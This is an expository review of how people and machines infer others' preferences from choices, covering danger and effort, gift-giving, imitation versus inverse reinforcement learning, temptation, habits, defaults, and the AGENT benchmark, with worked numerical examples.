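Danger can deter people, as effort does. Gjata, Ullman and colleagues (2022), in *What Could Go Wrong*, tested whether people also infer value from danger. In the study, 108 adults and 36 children aged six and seven watched a character jump over trenches to reach objects, and never saw the character fall. The trenches were all equally wide, so each jump took the same effort, but some were much deeper than others.

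Adults and children expected the agent to prefer the shallower of two trenches, and were more certain when the difference in depth was larger. They also expected it to risk a deeper trench for an object it liked more. For each extra point of liking on a seven-point scale, adults moved their estimate of the deepest trench the agent would accept by 11.8 points on a 100-point scale, and children by 7.0 points.

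The reverse inference, from depth to liking, was much weaker. Participants saw the character jump one trench for an object and refuse to jump one two units deeper, and then rated how much it liked the object. Adults' ratings rose by only 2.8 points out of 100 for each unit of depth. Children's ratings didn't reliably change with depth, and the slight trend was towards lower ratings for deeper trenches (p = 0.10). The questions used different scales, so these numbers aren't directly comparable, but the standardised effect was also much smaller for inferring liking (0.27) than for predicting depth (0.71).

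In a simple Bayesian model, an observer who can predict a character's choices from its preferences needs only a prior to infer the preferences from the choices. These results suggest that people don't always make this inference, or don't make it well. They don't show that infants outperform six-year-olds, because the tasks differed. Liu and colleagues tested only whether infants expected one goal over another, while Gjata and colleagues asked for a graded rating of one object at a time. A seven-year-old might use the slider inconsistently but still say correctly which of two objects the character liked more.

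Gjata and colleagues describe two ways to include danger in the calculation. The observer could subtract a danger penalty from the reward, alongside the effort:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A) − D(A)

Alternatively, the observer could list what might happen after the action, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, and then subtract effort:

U(A, S) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) · R(Sᵢ) − C(A)

In the second formula, Sᵢ is one possible outcome, such as landing safely or falling. The two formulas can give different results for a skilled jumper. Under the second, a 10% chance of a fall worth −100 lowers the expected utility by 10, but if the jumper cannot miss, the depth of the trench makes no difference. Under the first, a deep trench can still lower the jump's utility, perhaps because standing at the edge is frightening. The experiment didn't vary the chance of falling, so it can't show which calculation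 people use.

### Helping, refusing to help and giving money

People also consider effort when they judge a refusal to help. In an experiment that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe in their review, two-year-olds saw one puppet make a toy play music on the first attempt and another do so only after several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent work the toy. Before the refusals, the toddlers judged the more competent puppet to be nicer. Afterwards, they judged the less competent one to be nicer, though they still preferred to play with the more competent one. Helping would have taken the competent puppet little effort, so its refusal was better evidence that it didn't want to help.

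A generous act should be stronger evidence of concern when it costs the giver more, so a larger gift usually makes the giver look more generous. Horner, Btesh and colleagues (2026), in *When giving more makes you look worse*, found a case where a larger gift didn't have this effect. They asked 129 people to imagine receiving money from a series of acquaintances, each of whom had drawn a ball worth either $20 or $100. Participants saw how much each acquaintance shared and rated how much that person cared about them, from 1 to 7. On half of the trials, they also saw how much the acquaintance had drawn.

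When participants knew how much the giver had, larger gifts always got higher average ratings. When they didn't know, their ratings rose with gift size up to $20 and then fell at $25. Someone who gives $20 may be giving away everything, but someone who gives $25 must have drawn the $100 ball and kept $75.

Horner and colleagues model the giver's utility as

U(a) = f(E − a) + λ · f(a)

where E is how much the giver drew, a is the gift and λ is the weight the giver puts on the other person's welfare compared with their own. The function f turns money into utility. The best-fitting version uses a logarithm, so each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. The giver chooses by the Boltzmann formula, and the observer infers λ and E together. Finally, the observer averages the estimate of λ over the possible values of E, giving more weight to the more probable ones.

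With a plain logarithm and a giver who makes no mistakes, the utility is highest when

λ = a / (E − a)

A rich giver who gives $20 therefore has a λ of 20/80, or 0.25, and one who gives $25 has a λ of 0.33. A poor giver who gives $15 has a λ of 3, and giving the full $20 would make λ infinite. Horner and colleagues add a small amount inside the logarithm to avoid this. Giving $25 instead of $20 makes a rich giver look slightly more generous, but it also rules out the possibility that the giver is poor and extremely generous.

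That possibility can reverse the ratings even if it is unlikely. Suppose an observer would rate a poor person who gives everything at 7, a rich person who gives $20 at 3, and a rich person who gives $25 at 3.2. The $20 gift gets the higher average rating if the observer thinks there is more than a 5% chance that its giver is poor.

The reversal doesn't depend on diminishing returns. Even if a dollar meant as much to a rich giver as to a poor one, $20 would be the most a poor giver could offer, while a rich giver would have passed up many larger gifts. Rejected options matter here, as in the candy experiments, but now the gift itself is evidence about what those options were.

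The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average ratings, and it fitted much better than two simple models in which a larger gift always looks kinder. Horner and colleagues had planned to use money itself as utility but switched to its logarithm after seeing the data, so part of the good fit may come from that choice. The two simple models can't produce the dip at $25 with any adjustment, because their predictions only rise with the size of the gift.

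The choice of gift sizes may have made the dip larger. Gifts were fixed percentages of what the giver had drawn, and 20% wasn't among them, so when participants could see the draw, a gift of exactly $20 always came from a poor giver. Anyone who noticed this had an extra reason to assume that an unknown giver of $20 was poor. Still, participants' ratings for gifts below $25 from unknown givers fell between those for known rich and known poor givers, as expected if people average over both possibilities.

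People took into account what a $25 gift ruled out, but largely neglected how common rich givers were to begin with. Some saw a machine in which 20% of the balls were worth $100, and others saw one in which 80% were. The fitted model suggests that they treated these chances as about 41% and 61%, and the difference between the groups' ratings was too small to be reliable.

Horner and colleagues don't expect larger gifts to look worse in every setting, because their effect depends on givers having one of only two possible amounts of money, with a sharp limit at $20. If wealth varied smoothly, observers could usually infer little from an extra $5 about how much the giver had. In the experiment's setting, a rich person who only wanted to look generous would do better to give $20 than $25. If observers came to expect this, a $20 gift would be weaker evidence of generosity, because some givers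 would be rich people hoping to pass for poor.

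## Inferring reward or copying frequency: observers of slot machine choices

A newcomer to a town can find a good restaurant by eating where the locals eat most often, without working out what they like. If his tastes match theirs, this may work about as well as inferring their preferences, and it takes less thought. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, tested whether people infer others' preferences or copy their most frequent choices. Participants watched somebody else choose and then chose for themselves, and the researchers compared how well an IRL model and a copying model explained the participants' choices.

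### Three machines with hidden prizes

Fifty people first ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs of them. The researchers used each person's ranking to build two artificial players, one with similar tastes to that person and one with very different tastes. Participants believed that both players were real men on a video feed. They watched each player choose between foods until they knew his preferences, and all later recalled both players' rankings correctly.

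The player then moved on to three slot machines. Each machine gave out the same three foods (his favourite, a middling one and his least favourite), but with different fixed probabilities. Two of the three machines were available on each trial. Participants watched 100 of the player's choices and, in between, made 50 of their own. They knew that the player saw which food came out, but they never saw any food themselves, even after their own choices. At the end, the researchers picked one of the participant's choices at random and served a food from that machine, so participants had a reason to find the machine that tended to give the best food.

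Participants did all of this except the first ranking in a 3-tesla functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The researchers excluded seven people because of head movement or technical problems, leaving 43.

This task reverses the usual IRL problem, because the observer knows what the agent wants and must infer what each action produces. If a man who loves olives keeps returning to one machine, it probably gives out olives. Success at this task therefore doesn't show that people can infer unknown tastes. The earlier phase, in which participants learned the player's tastes, was closer to ordinary IRL, but the paper doesn't report the brain data from that phase.

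### Two update rules

A full Bayesian observer would consider every sequence of foods the player might have received, which is far too much to calculate. Collette and colleagues therefore used a shortcut. The observer starts with a belief about how likely each machine is to give each food, and number 1 is the player's favourite food and number 3 his least favourite. When the player chooses machine c, the observer updates the belief about each food i:

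P(i | c) ← εᵢ · P(i | c)

For the machine he rejected, the observer applies the same three constants in reverse order. She then rescales each machine's probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the constants are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the observer starts out thinking all three foods are equally likely. After one choice, the probabilities for the chosen machine become 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%. On her own turn, the observer picks the machine whose likely foods suit her tastes, with some noise.

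The copying model doesn't represent food at all. Each machine has a value V, which starts at 0.5 and rises whenever the player chooses that machine:

V ← V + η · (1 − V)

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Plain copying would fail badly with the dissimilar player, because the observer would end up with the food she likes least. Collette and colleagues therefore let the observer turn the values around before choosing:

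V_self = (1 − θ) · V + θ · (1 − V)

When θ is 0 she copies the player, and when θ is 1 she prefers whatever he avoids.

The copying model is a weaker alternative than it looks because V can only increase. With η at 0.1, a machine chosen ten times has a value of 0.83 and one chosen fifty times 0.997, so over a long session every machine's value approaches 1 and the differences between them shrink. A second copying model avoids this by also lowering the value of the rejected machine. A third model infers how the player ranks the machines without considering what they contain. The IRL model explained participants' choices better than all three.

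Like the other model, the IRL model starts from how often the player chose each machine. If he has chosen a machine n times and rejected it m times, the shortcut makes the odds of his favourite food over his least favourite equal to (ε₁/ε₃) raised to the power n − m. With the constants above, ten more choices than rejections give odds of about 12 to 1. These odds do not depend on which machine he turned down, whereas the adults who judged bags of candy did allow for what the chooser had rejected. In the IRL model, the observer turns the counts into beliefs about food and can then apply her own tastes.

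### Why the middle machine separates the models

The artificial players valued their three foods at 3, 2 and 1, so they chose the best machine most often, the worst least often and the middle one about half the times it was available. Copying reproduces this pattern. Reversing the values swaps the best and worst machines but leaves the middle one in place, because V_self = θ + (1 − 2θ)V is linear in V. This formula can reverse or shrink the gaps between machines but can't change their relative sizes.

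The values people place on foods needn't be evenly spaced. Suppose the player likes crackers most, then raisins, then olives, and the observer has the opposite ranking. The first machine gives crackers, raisins and olives with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the second with 20%, 60% and 20%, and the third with 10%, 20% and 70%. The observer values olives at 3 and crackers at 1, and her consistency parameter β is 3. If she has worked out what the machines contain, how often she chooses the second machine depends on how much she likes raisins.

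| Her value for raisins | Middle machine chosen over her worst | Middle machine chosen over her best | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 67% | 5% | 36% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| 2.9 | 95% | 33% | 64% |

A copier who reverses the player's values would average about 50% in every row. But participants varied a lot in how often they chose the middle machine after watching the dissimilar player, and the IRL model matched this variation much more closely than the copying model did.

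Collette and colleagues partly acknowledge a weakness in this evidence. They estimated the three constants from each participant's own choices, and they say that the constants can reflect differences in taste as well as how beliefs change. Some of the IRL model's success with the middle machine may therefore come from having a free parameter for it. Their measure of fit for each participant penalises extra parameters, and simulations showed that the comparison could distinguish the two models. But neither check includes a copying model with its own adjustment for the middle machine. A better test would measure how much each participant likes the middle food beforehand and use that to predict their choices.

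Another good test would be to pair machines from separate sessions. An observer who knows what each machine contains can compare them immediately, whereas a copier knows only how often the player chose each machine over the others in its session. Collette and colleagues predict that a copier would be "hopelessly lost" here, but they didn't run this experiment.

### When the player's tastes were different

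The IRL model fit almost every participant better, with both the similar and the dissimilar player. Participants' choice frequencies correlated with the player's at 0.7 for the similar player and 0.6 for the dissimilar one when the machines were ranked by each person's own tastes. Participants chose their own best machine about equally often in both cases, but after watching the dissimilar player they chose their middle machine less often and their worst one more often.

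Plain copying can't explain this, since it would have led them to their worst machine. Copying with imperfect reversal should have made them choose their best machine less often without changing how often they chose the middle one, and that didn't happen either. This comparison doesn't depend on the fitted constants, so it is separate evidence for inference, although both differences were significant only at the 5% level.

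### Brain activity while watching

While participants watched, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain's midline, rose with the chosen machine's value to the player, for both players. If the region had tracked the machine's value to the participant, the relationship should have reversed for the dissimilar player. The researchers found no region that tracked the participant's own values during observation. The IRL model also explained activity in the front part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex better than the copying model did.

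Activity in other regions tracked how far each observed choice should have changed the observer's beliefs about the food in the chosen machine. These regions included the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that often appears in studies of how people think about other minds. No region's activity matched the copying model's learning signal at the same threshold.

Participants whose prefrontal activity followed the dissimilar player's values more closely also chose better for themselves (r = 0.39). Collette and colleagues report a weaker, non-significant correlation for the temporoparietal junction (r = 0.17), but with 43 people, the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance. The scans support the idea that participants considered the machines from the player's point of view, but they can't show that the brain uses this particular update rule.

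### The reviewers' objections

In the reviews that eLife published alongside the paper, the most serious worry was that the researchers had looked for effects in small spheres, 12 mm across or in radius, placed around peaks from their own laboratory's earlier work. Choosing regions this way makes it easier for researchers to find what they expect, even unintentionally. Collette and colleagues responded convincingly. They reported that the main results survived a correction for searching the whole brain, and they dropped the spheres. For the model comparison, they switched to a region defined by a standard anatomical atlas.

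The reviewers also asked why one behavioural test was one-tailed when others weren't. In that test, participants did worse overall with the dissimilar player (p = 0.04), but a two-tailed test would give about 0.08. Collette and colleagues said that they had naturally expected worse performance when tastes differed. That is reasonable, but it can't rule out the reviewers' suspicion that the team chose the test after seeing the result. The issue matters little to the case for inference, which doesn't require people to do worse.

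The reviewers thought the stated head movement limit of 10 mm was lax. Collette and colleagues replied that no included participant had moved by more than one voxel (3 mm) between scans. They also said they had removed references to results that passed only a more lenient threshold, but the published discussion still mentions one, in the ventral striatum.

### Later tests with a hidden goal

In *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning*, Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty (2019) set a problem closer to ordinary IRL. Participants could see what proportion of red, green and blue tokens each slot machine gave out, but they weren't told which colour was valuable. The player they watched knew the valuable colour, which changed from time to time, and always chose the best machine they could. One of the three machines was unavailable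 on each trial, so the player's last choice was often a poor guide to the participant's best option.

Two groups of 30 people did the task, and the researchers preregistered their analysis before testing the second group. In both groups, participants' choices depended on the colour they could have inferred and, separately, on what the player had recently done. The table shows how well several models predicted the choices of people left out of the fitting (guessing would score 50%), along with a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

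| Model | Accuracy, first and second group | Penalised fit, first and second group |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the valuable colour | 68.3%, 67.9% | 2384, 2368 |
| Copying, learned over many trials | 71.3%, 71.6% | 2448, 2455 |
| Mixture of the two | 76.5%, 74.9% | 2296, 2321 |
| Mixture of inference and copying the latest action | 76.5%, 76.2% | 2236, 2241 |

Copying alone predicted new people better, while inference alone had the better penalised fit, so neither was clearly better overall. Models that mixed the two did better than either alone. People relied more on inference when the valuable colour changed often, which made old actions misleading, and more on copying when the machines' contents made the valuable colour harder to use. Charpentier and colleagues added the last model after the brain signals for slower copying failed to replicate in the second group, so it wasn't part of the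 preregistered test.

That model has since done well in a separate experiment. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman, in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies* (2025), turned the task into a fishing game and analysed data from 226 people. A mixture of inferring the goal and copying the latest action again fitted best, but this time inference alone fitted clearly better than copying alone.

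The most direct evidence comes from a sequence at the start of each block. For example, boat A might have an 80% chance of catching the valuable fish, boat B a 20% chance and boat C none. A mentor, who knows which fish is valuable, chooses B over C, then A over C, then B over C again. The participant then chooses between A and B. The mentor has chosen B more often and more recently, but only because A wasn't available. On average, participants chose boat A, which fits inference, 62% of the time.

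Levy and colleagues expected people to infer more and copy less when there was more to gain, because they assumed inference takes more mental effort. Multiplying the reward by ten made no detectable difference (p = 0.84). They suggest that inference may have been easy here, since participants knew which fish each boat tended to catch.

Copying can also change how much people value an option. Across three experiments, *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* found that learners treated a demonstrator's choice as if it were a reward for the chosen option, without needing an explicit model of the demonstrator. They also copied skilled demonstrators more. People can infer goals when they learn from others, but these results and the mixtures make it unlikely that they always do.

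### What a costly lever would add

The slot machines in the study by Collette and colleagues all took the same effort to play, and none had a separate price, so an observer could ignore cost without making a mistake. The study supports inference over copying in this task, but it provides no evidence about whether people allow for costs. The same is true of the token and fishing games. The study of infants who saw a character reach two goals equally often, over barriers of different heights, provides more relevant evidence.

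A small change to the slot machines would test this in adults. Suppose a player values the cracker machine 0.6 more than the raisin machine, but its lever is so stiff that the extra effort of pulling it subtracts 0.9 from the value of choosing it. With β at 3, he chooses the cracker machine only 29% of the time when offered both. An observer who shares his tastes, and whose own levers are all easy to pull, should still choose the cracker machine.

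A copier would choose the raisin machine. So would an observer using the shortcut IRL rule, because it treats every choice as a sign of better food, whatever the lever was like. To get the right answer, the observer has to add back the effort:

−0.9 / 3 + 0.9 = 0.6

The model that outperformed copying in the original experiment would therefore make the same mistake as the copier, unless it accounted for the stiff lever's effect on the player's choices.

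## When a choice does not show what someone wants

An observer can see that a lever is stiff or a bus ride is long, and allow for the effort or time when inferring what someone wants. Other reasons for rarely choosing something are harder to see. A woman may never eat at the noodle shop she would like best because she doesn't know it has opened. Or she may know about it but give in to a doughnut on the way, walk to her usual canteen without thinking, or eat whatever her employer ordered for everybody.

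A choice can be almost no evidence of what someone prefers if they may not have known about the alternative. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the woman values noodles 1 unit more than canteen food or 1 unit less, with the consistency parameter β at 1. She then eats in the canteen ten times in a row. If the observer is certain that she knows about the noodle shop, the probability that she prefers noodles falls from 50% to 0.005%. If the observer allows a 10% chance that she has never heard of it, the probability falls to 21% after three dinners, then climbs to 42% after ten. It climbs because a noisy chooser who knew about the shop would probably have tried it by then, so the observer increasingly suspects that she doesn't know about it, in which case her dinners are no evidence about whether she prefers noodles.

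### Setting out for the café and stopping for a doughnut

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers false beliefs and temptation along with preferences. The program is shown an agent walking around a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. It compares many possible agents that differ in their tastes, their beliefs about what is open, how noisily they choose and how they treat delay. Because it infers all of these together, as the naive utility calculus does with rewards and costs, it can conclude that the agent either likes doughnuts or is easily tempted by them.

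Temptation requires a new way of discounting. With a constant discount factor γ, each day of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion, so someone who prefers the larger of two rewards a month ahead will still prefer it on the day. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward at delay d keeps only this fraction of its value:

1 / (1 + kd)

A higher k means more impatience. With k at 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days has a discounted value of $3.44, compared with $3.23 for $100 in 30 days. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth the full $100, while the $110, still a day away, is worth $55.

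Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent who discount like this. A naive agent expects her preferences to stay the same, while a sophisticated agent foresees that they will change. Their naive agent, Alice, walks towards the café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. This is odd whatever she prefers, because she could have continued to the café, and the other doughnut shop was closer to where she started.

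An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the café is worth 14 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 5, k is 1, and delay is measured in steps. The café is six steps from the start. One doughnut shop is on the way, four steps from the start, and the other is three steps from the start in the opposite direction. The table shows what each place is worth to her as she walks.

| Steps walked | Nearer doughnut shop | Doughnut shop on the way | Café |
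|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

The café is the best option until she reaches the door of the doughnut shop, where an immediate doughnut beats a better meal two steps later. If she never errs, the café must be worth more than 8.75, or she would have gone to the nearer doughnut shop, and less than 15, or she would have kept walking. The program of Evans and colleagues similarly infers that a naive Alice likes the café more than doughnuts, but not too much more. In their richer model, each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so a doughnut can be pleasant to eat and unpleasant afterwards.

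Beth has Alice's tastes but is sophisticated. She knows that she would stop for a doughnut on the direct road, and at the start that doughnut is worth only 1.00 to her. An eight-step detour to the café avoids both doughnut shops and is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, so she takes it.

### Treating the stop as noise

An observer who knows nothing of temptation might attribute every deviation to Boltzmann noise, with β at 1. If Alice valued the café 9 units more than a doughnut, she would go into the doughnut shop about once in 8,100 walks. If she valued the doughnut 9 units more, she would go in almost every time, and the probability that she would choose the farther shop would be about one half, because walking carries no penalty in this example. An observer who started with even odds would therefore conclude, by about 4,000 to 1, that she prefers doughnuts.

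Suppose the observer adds a third possibility, equally likely at the start, that Alice is the naive discounter in the table. That agent would take the road towards the café 62% of the time and then turn in for a doughnut 58% of the time, so the whole path has a probability of 36%. The observer, who was nearly certain that Alice preferred doughnuts, now thinks there is a 42% chance that she prefers the café.

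Alice's choice on another evening can settle the question. Suppose she starts three steps from the café and three steps from a doughnut shop, in opposite directions, and goes to the café. A naive discounter with her tastes would do this 90% of the time and a doughnut lover almost never, so the probability that she prefers the café rises above 99.9%. An observer who can explain departures from her preferences only as noise must treat one of the two evenings as extremely unlikely or decide that Alice is very erratic. Evans and colleagues report that a model without temptation has this problem with their examples and makes very uncertain predictions of future choices.

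In the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2017) give the example of Fred, who smokes every day and has tried several times to quit. He knows the health risks, so ignorance doesn't explain his smoking. Random noise in his choices doesn't explain it either, because he smokes so predictably, and his smoking is no reason to expect him to act randomly in other situations.

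They also discuss procrastination. Suppose a woman has a report to write. Writing it has a utility of −4 that day and brings a reward of 9 the next day, each day of waiting has a utility of −0.1, and k is again 1. Writing today is worth −4 + 9/2 = 0.5 to her. Writing tomorrow is worth more, −4/2 + 9/3 − 0.1 = 0.9, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every day until the deadline, when she can no longer wait. Over ten days, she puts the report off nine times and then writes it, although every day she thought it was worth writing.

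### How people explained the same paths

Evans and colleagues checked the program against human judgements. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw two trips that suggested the agent preferred the café, and they knew that its beliefs were accurate. They then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's path from 1 to 3. The explanations for Alice were temptation, a wish for variety, a liking for doughnuts, and the café being too far away. Participants rated temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. This shows that people recognise temptation, but not that they can infer a preference in spite of it, because the participants had already seen evidence of what the agent liked.

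In the second experiment, 71 participants saw one of the paths without any history and wrote their own explanations. They gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation. Alice might not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the farther one better. Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop, which was closed in this version. The program also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities, like the range from 8.75 to 15 above. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading explanations, but this was an easy test because there were only four categories, one of which was "other".

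In the third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose doughnuts on two trips and take Beth's detour to the café on a third, and then directly judged which the agent preferred. The program gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants said it did. Evans and colleagues report a 95% margin of ±7 points for the participants' figure. But if each participant answered once, 7 points is one standard error, and the 95% margin is about ±14.

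Participants were therefore split roughly evenly. If people simply inferred a preference for whatever someone chooses most often, nearly all of them would have said doughnuts, so the split is evidence against that idea. But it doesn't show that most people infer the opposite. The two percentages also measure different things. If all 50 participants had been 59% sure of the café and had given the answer they thought more likely, all 50 would have said café.

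### When the choice was a habit

Habits form when an action has brought rewards many times, and they can persist after the reward has gone. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food and later, away from the lever, became ill after eating it. Moderately trained rats then stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats continued. An IRL program that assumed the extensively trained rats were planning would infer that they still wanted the food.

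Habit also weakens one of the best ways to separate reward from cost, which is to watch someone after the costs change. The woman from the diary values the distant restaurant, B, 1.614 more than the one next door, A, but goes to B on only 20% of evenings. Suppose a new tram makes both trips equally easy. If she thought about the choice each time, she would go to B on 83% of evenings. But if she repeats her old pattern without thinking on seven evenings in ten, B's share rises to only 39%. An observer who assumes that she plans every dinner would infer that she prefers A by 0.45.

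Gershman and colleagues found that people could explain someone's behaviour by habit after learning of it, but few had predicted it. Their 264 participants watched someone take the same route home either twice or eight times, and then a shortcut opened. Most participants predicted that the person would take the shortcut, 94% after two trips and 86% after eight. When they learned that the person had kept to the old route, 43% and 57%, respectively, mentioned habit or routine in their explanations.

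Asking directly about habit changed participants' answers. In one version, 51 participants read that the person might have formed a habit and estimated its effect after 5 to 100 days of commuting. Their estimates of how likely the person was to miss the shortcut rose with the number of days, but levelled off at around 50%. When 33 others answered without any mention of habit, their estimates showed no reliable rise.

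People are more likely to attribute small actions to habit. In another experiment, a man started a new job and learned that his office doorknob jammed when turned anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned anticlockwise, although he had no reason to want the door to jam.

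A follow-up varied how quickly he acted. With anticlockwise knobs at home, the average prediction was 33 if he turned the knob immediately and 64 if he hesitated. People here took speed as a sign of habit, whereas in the studies of decision time described earlier they took it as a sign of a strong preference. An observer who sees a quick choice therefore has to consider both explanations.

### When the choice was the default

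A default is the option someone gets, or that others expect them to take, unless they choose differently. In earlier research, people judged that a diner who ordered salad cared more about healthy eating if the default was chips than if it was salad. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner (2025), in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, proposed that people treat a default as another possible cause of the choice. Someone who accepts a default salad may like salad or may be following a recommendation, so the choice is weaker evidence that they like it. On this account, people would discount the choice as evidence only when the default gives a plausible reason for it other than preference.

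In one experiment, 120 adults saw stories about children choosing broccoli or chocolate at school, after parents had marked one of the bowls as a good choice. Participants rated each child's preference from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

| Child's choice | Accepted the parents' pick | Went against the parents' pick |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

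Participants treated a child's choice of broccoli as much stronger evidence of liking it when the parents had picked chocolate. When the child chose chocolate, the parents' pick made no reliable difference to the ratings. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner suggest that a parent who recommends chocolate is giving permission to indulge, so a child who takes it is probably doing what they want anyway. The ratings for chocolate were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a difference, but the pattern was the same when another 120 participants used a scale from −100 to 100.

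The results support the idea that a default competes with preference as an explanation, but they don't show that permission to indulge is the reason chocolate was different. Suppose an observer thinks that 80% of children prefer chocolate by 2 units and the rest prefer broccoli by 2, and that a parent's pick adds 1 unit to either snack. With β at 1, a child who takes broccoli has a 47% probability of preferring it if the parents picked broccoli and 79% if they picked chocolate. A child who takes chocolate has a 93% probability of preferring it if the parents picked chocolate and 98% if they picked broccoli. The parents' pick adds the same amount in both cases, but it changes the inference less for chocolate because the observer was already fairly sure that the child liked it. A snack that adults expect children to like about as much as chocolate would make a better test.

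Liu, McKenzie and Schachner acknowledge that the parents' pick was also more of a recommendation than a true default, because every child still had to choose a bowl. They found the opposite pattern in children aged seven and eight to the one in adults, and don't yet know why. For these children, the parents' pick mattered for chocolate but not for broccoli. The researchers also predict that adults will stop discounting an accepted default if it was set at random or by someone the chooser distrusts, but this study didn't test either case.

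### When an option comes to mind

An option can also reveal a preference without being chosen. In an example from the preprint *Inverse option generation*, a friend deciding what to cook for a vegetarian couple suggests pizza, burritos or penne alfredo, then settles on a stir-fry. Pizza comes to mind easily because it is common, but penne alfredo is a less obvious idea, so the friend may be especially fond of it. Participants in four studies made inferences like this, apparently by reasoning backwards from how options come to mind.

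Suppose 20% of people love any given dish. Pizza occurs to 95% of those who love it and 90% of everyone else, while penne alfredo occurs to 14% of those who love it and 5% of everyone else. Hearing the friend mention pizza raises the probability that she loves it only from 20% to 21%, but hearing her mention penne alfredo raises it to 41%. An IRL program that recorded only the options and the final choice would treat her rejection of the penne as evidence that she doesn't like it, even though the fact that she thought of it may be evidence that she does.

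What an observer can infer from the number of options also depends on how the set was formed. In the candy experiments, the researchers set the options, and leaving more bags behind was stronger evidence of liking the chosen one. *Who Likes It More?* looked at sets that people form themselves from options they like enough to consider. Observers inferred that people liked each option more when the set was small, and liked the whole category more when it was large.

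The option that comes to mind may still not be what the person wants now. *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them* reports nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. It found that people generate options using cached value, a stored estimate that takes little effort to use. Models of habit rely on the same kind of estimate, learned from past rewards. The friend may think of penne because she loved it as a student, even though she no longer cares for it.

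### Agreeing with observers and being right

A program and a group of people can explain a path in the same way and both be wrong. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which most people, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half the shortcuts that later opened. Yet at least 86% of their own participants expected the commuter to take the shortcut. A program that matched those participants would overestimate how much people plan. The maze and the commute were different tasks, so Gershman and colleagues say only that people may attribute actions to habit too rarely.

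A more basic difficulty is that Alice is fictional. Evans and colleagues drew her path and asked whether people explained it as the program did, so there were no real preferences to compare with either explanation. By contrast, the study of decision speed described earlier could compare observers' estimates with the preferences of the people they had watched. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for future work.

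If Alice were a real person, a researcher would still have to decide what counts as her preference. *What are biases, anyway?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, distinguishes preferences inferred from actions by assuming full rationality, preferences that people state, and preferences as internal judgements. Alice's last action suggests that she prefers the doughnut, but if asked at the start, she would have said the café. The program uses the earlier answer, because it defines her preference as her utility before discounting. That seems reasonable if she regrets the doughnut, but less so if she eats it happily and thinks her plan was too strict. She would take the same path on the map in either case, and there are formal limits to what an observer can learn about preferences and biases together from behaviour alone.

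## Machine observers given the infants' tests

Evans and colleagues built a model of temptation into the program they used to explain Alice's walk. A neural network that learns to predict agents from examples starts with no such rule. It would have to learn from its training data that effort deters people, and that someone who makes an effort to get something probably values it. In 2021, two research groups turned experiments on infants into tests for systems of this kind. The scores they reported are now out of date, but the test designs are still useful.

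### A trial about cost and reward

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) contains 8,400 short 3D animations of a simple shape moving among walls, ramps, platforms and gaps. One of its four scenarios copies the experiment in which infants watched a character jump barriers of different heights. The observer first sees four videos. The shape crosses a medium obstacle to reach a red object but gives up when the obstacle is hard. It crosses an easy obstacle to reach a blue object but gives up when the obstacle is medium. Both objects then appear together for the first time, and the ending is surprising if the shape goes to the blue one.

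As in the infant experiment, counting visits gives no reason to expect a choice of one object over the other. In one version of the final video, the two routes are equally easy. In the other, a harder obstacle stands in front of the blue object. The second version is a weaker test, because an observer who forgot the first four videos and always expected the easier route would still answer correctly.

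Shu and colleagues tried two systems. The first, BIPaCK, is a Bayesian inverse planner. It receives the position and size of everything in the scene, rebuilds the scene in a physics engine, and tries out different rewards for the objects and different costs for the force needed to move. For each combination, it plans the path with the highest reward minus cost. It then compares that path with the one in the video:

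P(observed path | rewards, costs) ∝ exp(−β · distance between observed and planned path)

This resembles Boltzmann choice, except that a path's probability falls with its spatial distance from the best path rather than with its loss of utility. The surprise score for the final video is the average distance between the path shown and the paths the planner predicts.

The second system, ToMnet-G, is a neural network. It condenses the first videos into a list of numbers describing this particular shape, combines that list with the opening layout of the final video, and predicts a path. Its surprise score is the gap between the predicted path and the real one. The training set has 1,920 trials, all with unsurprising endings.

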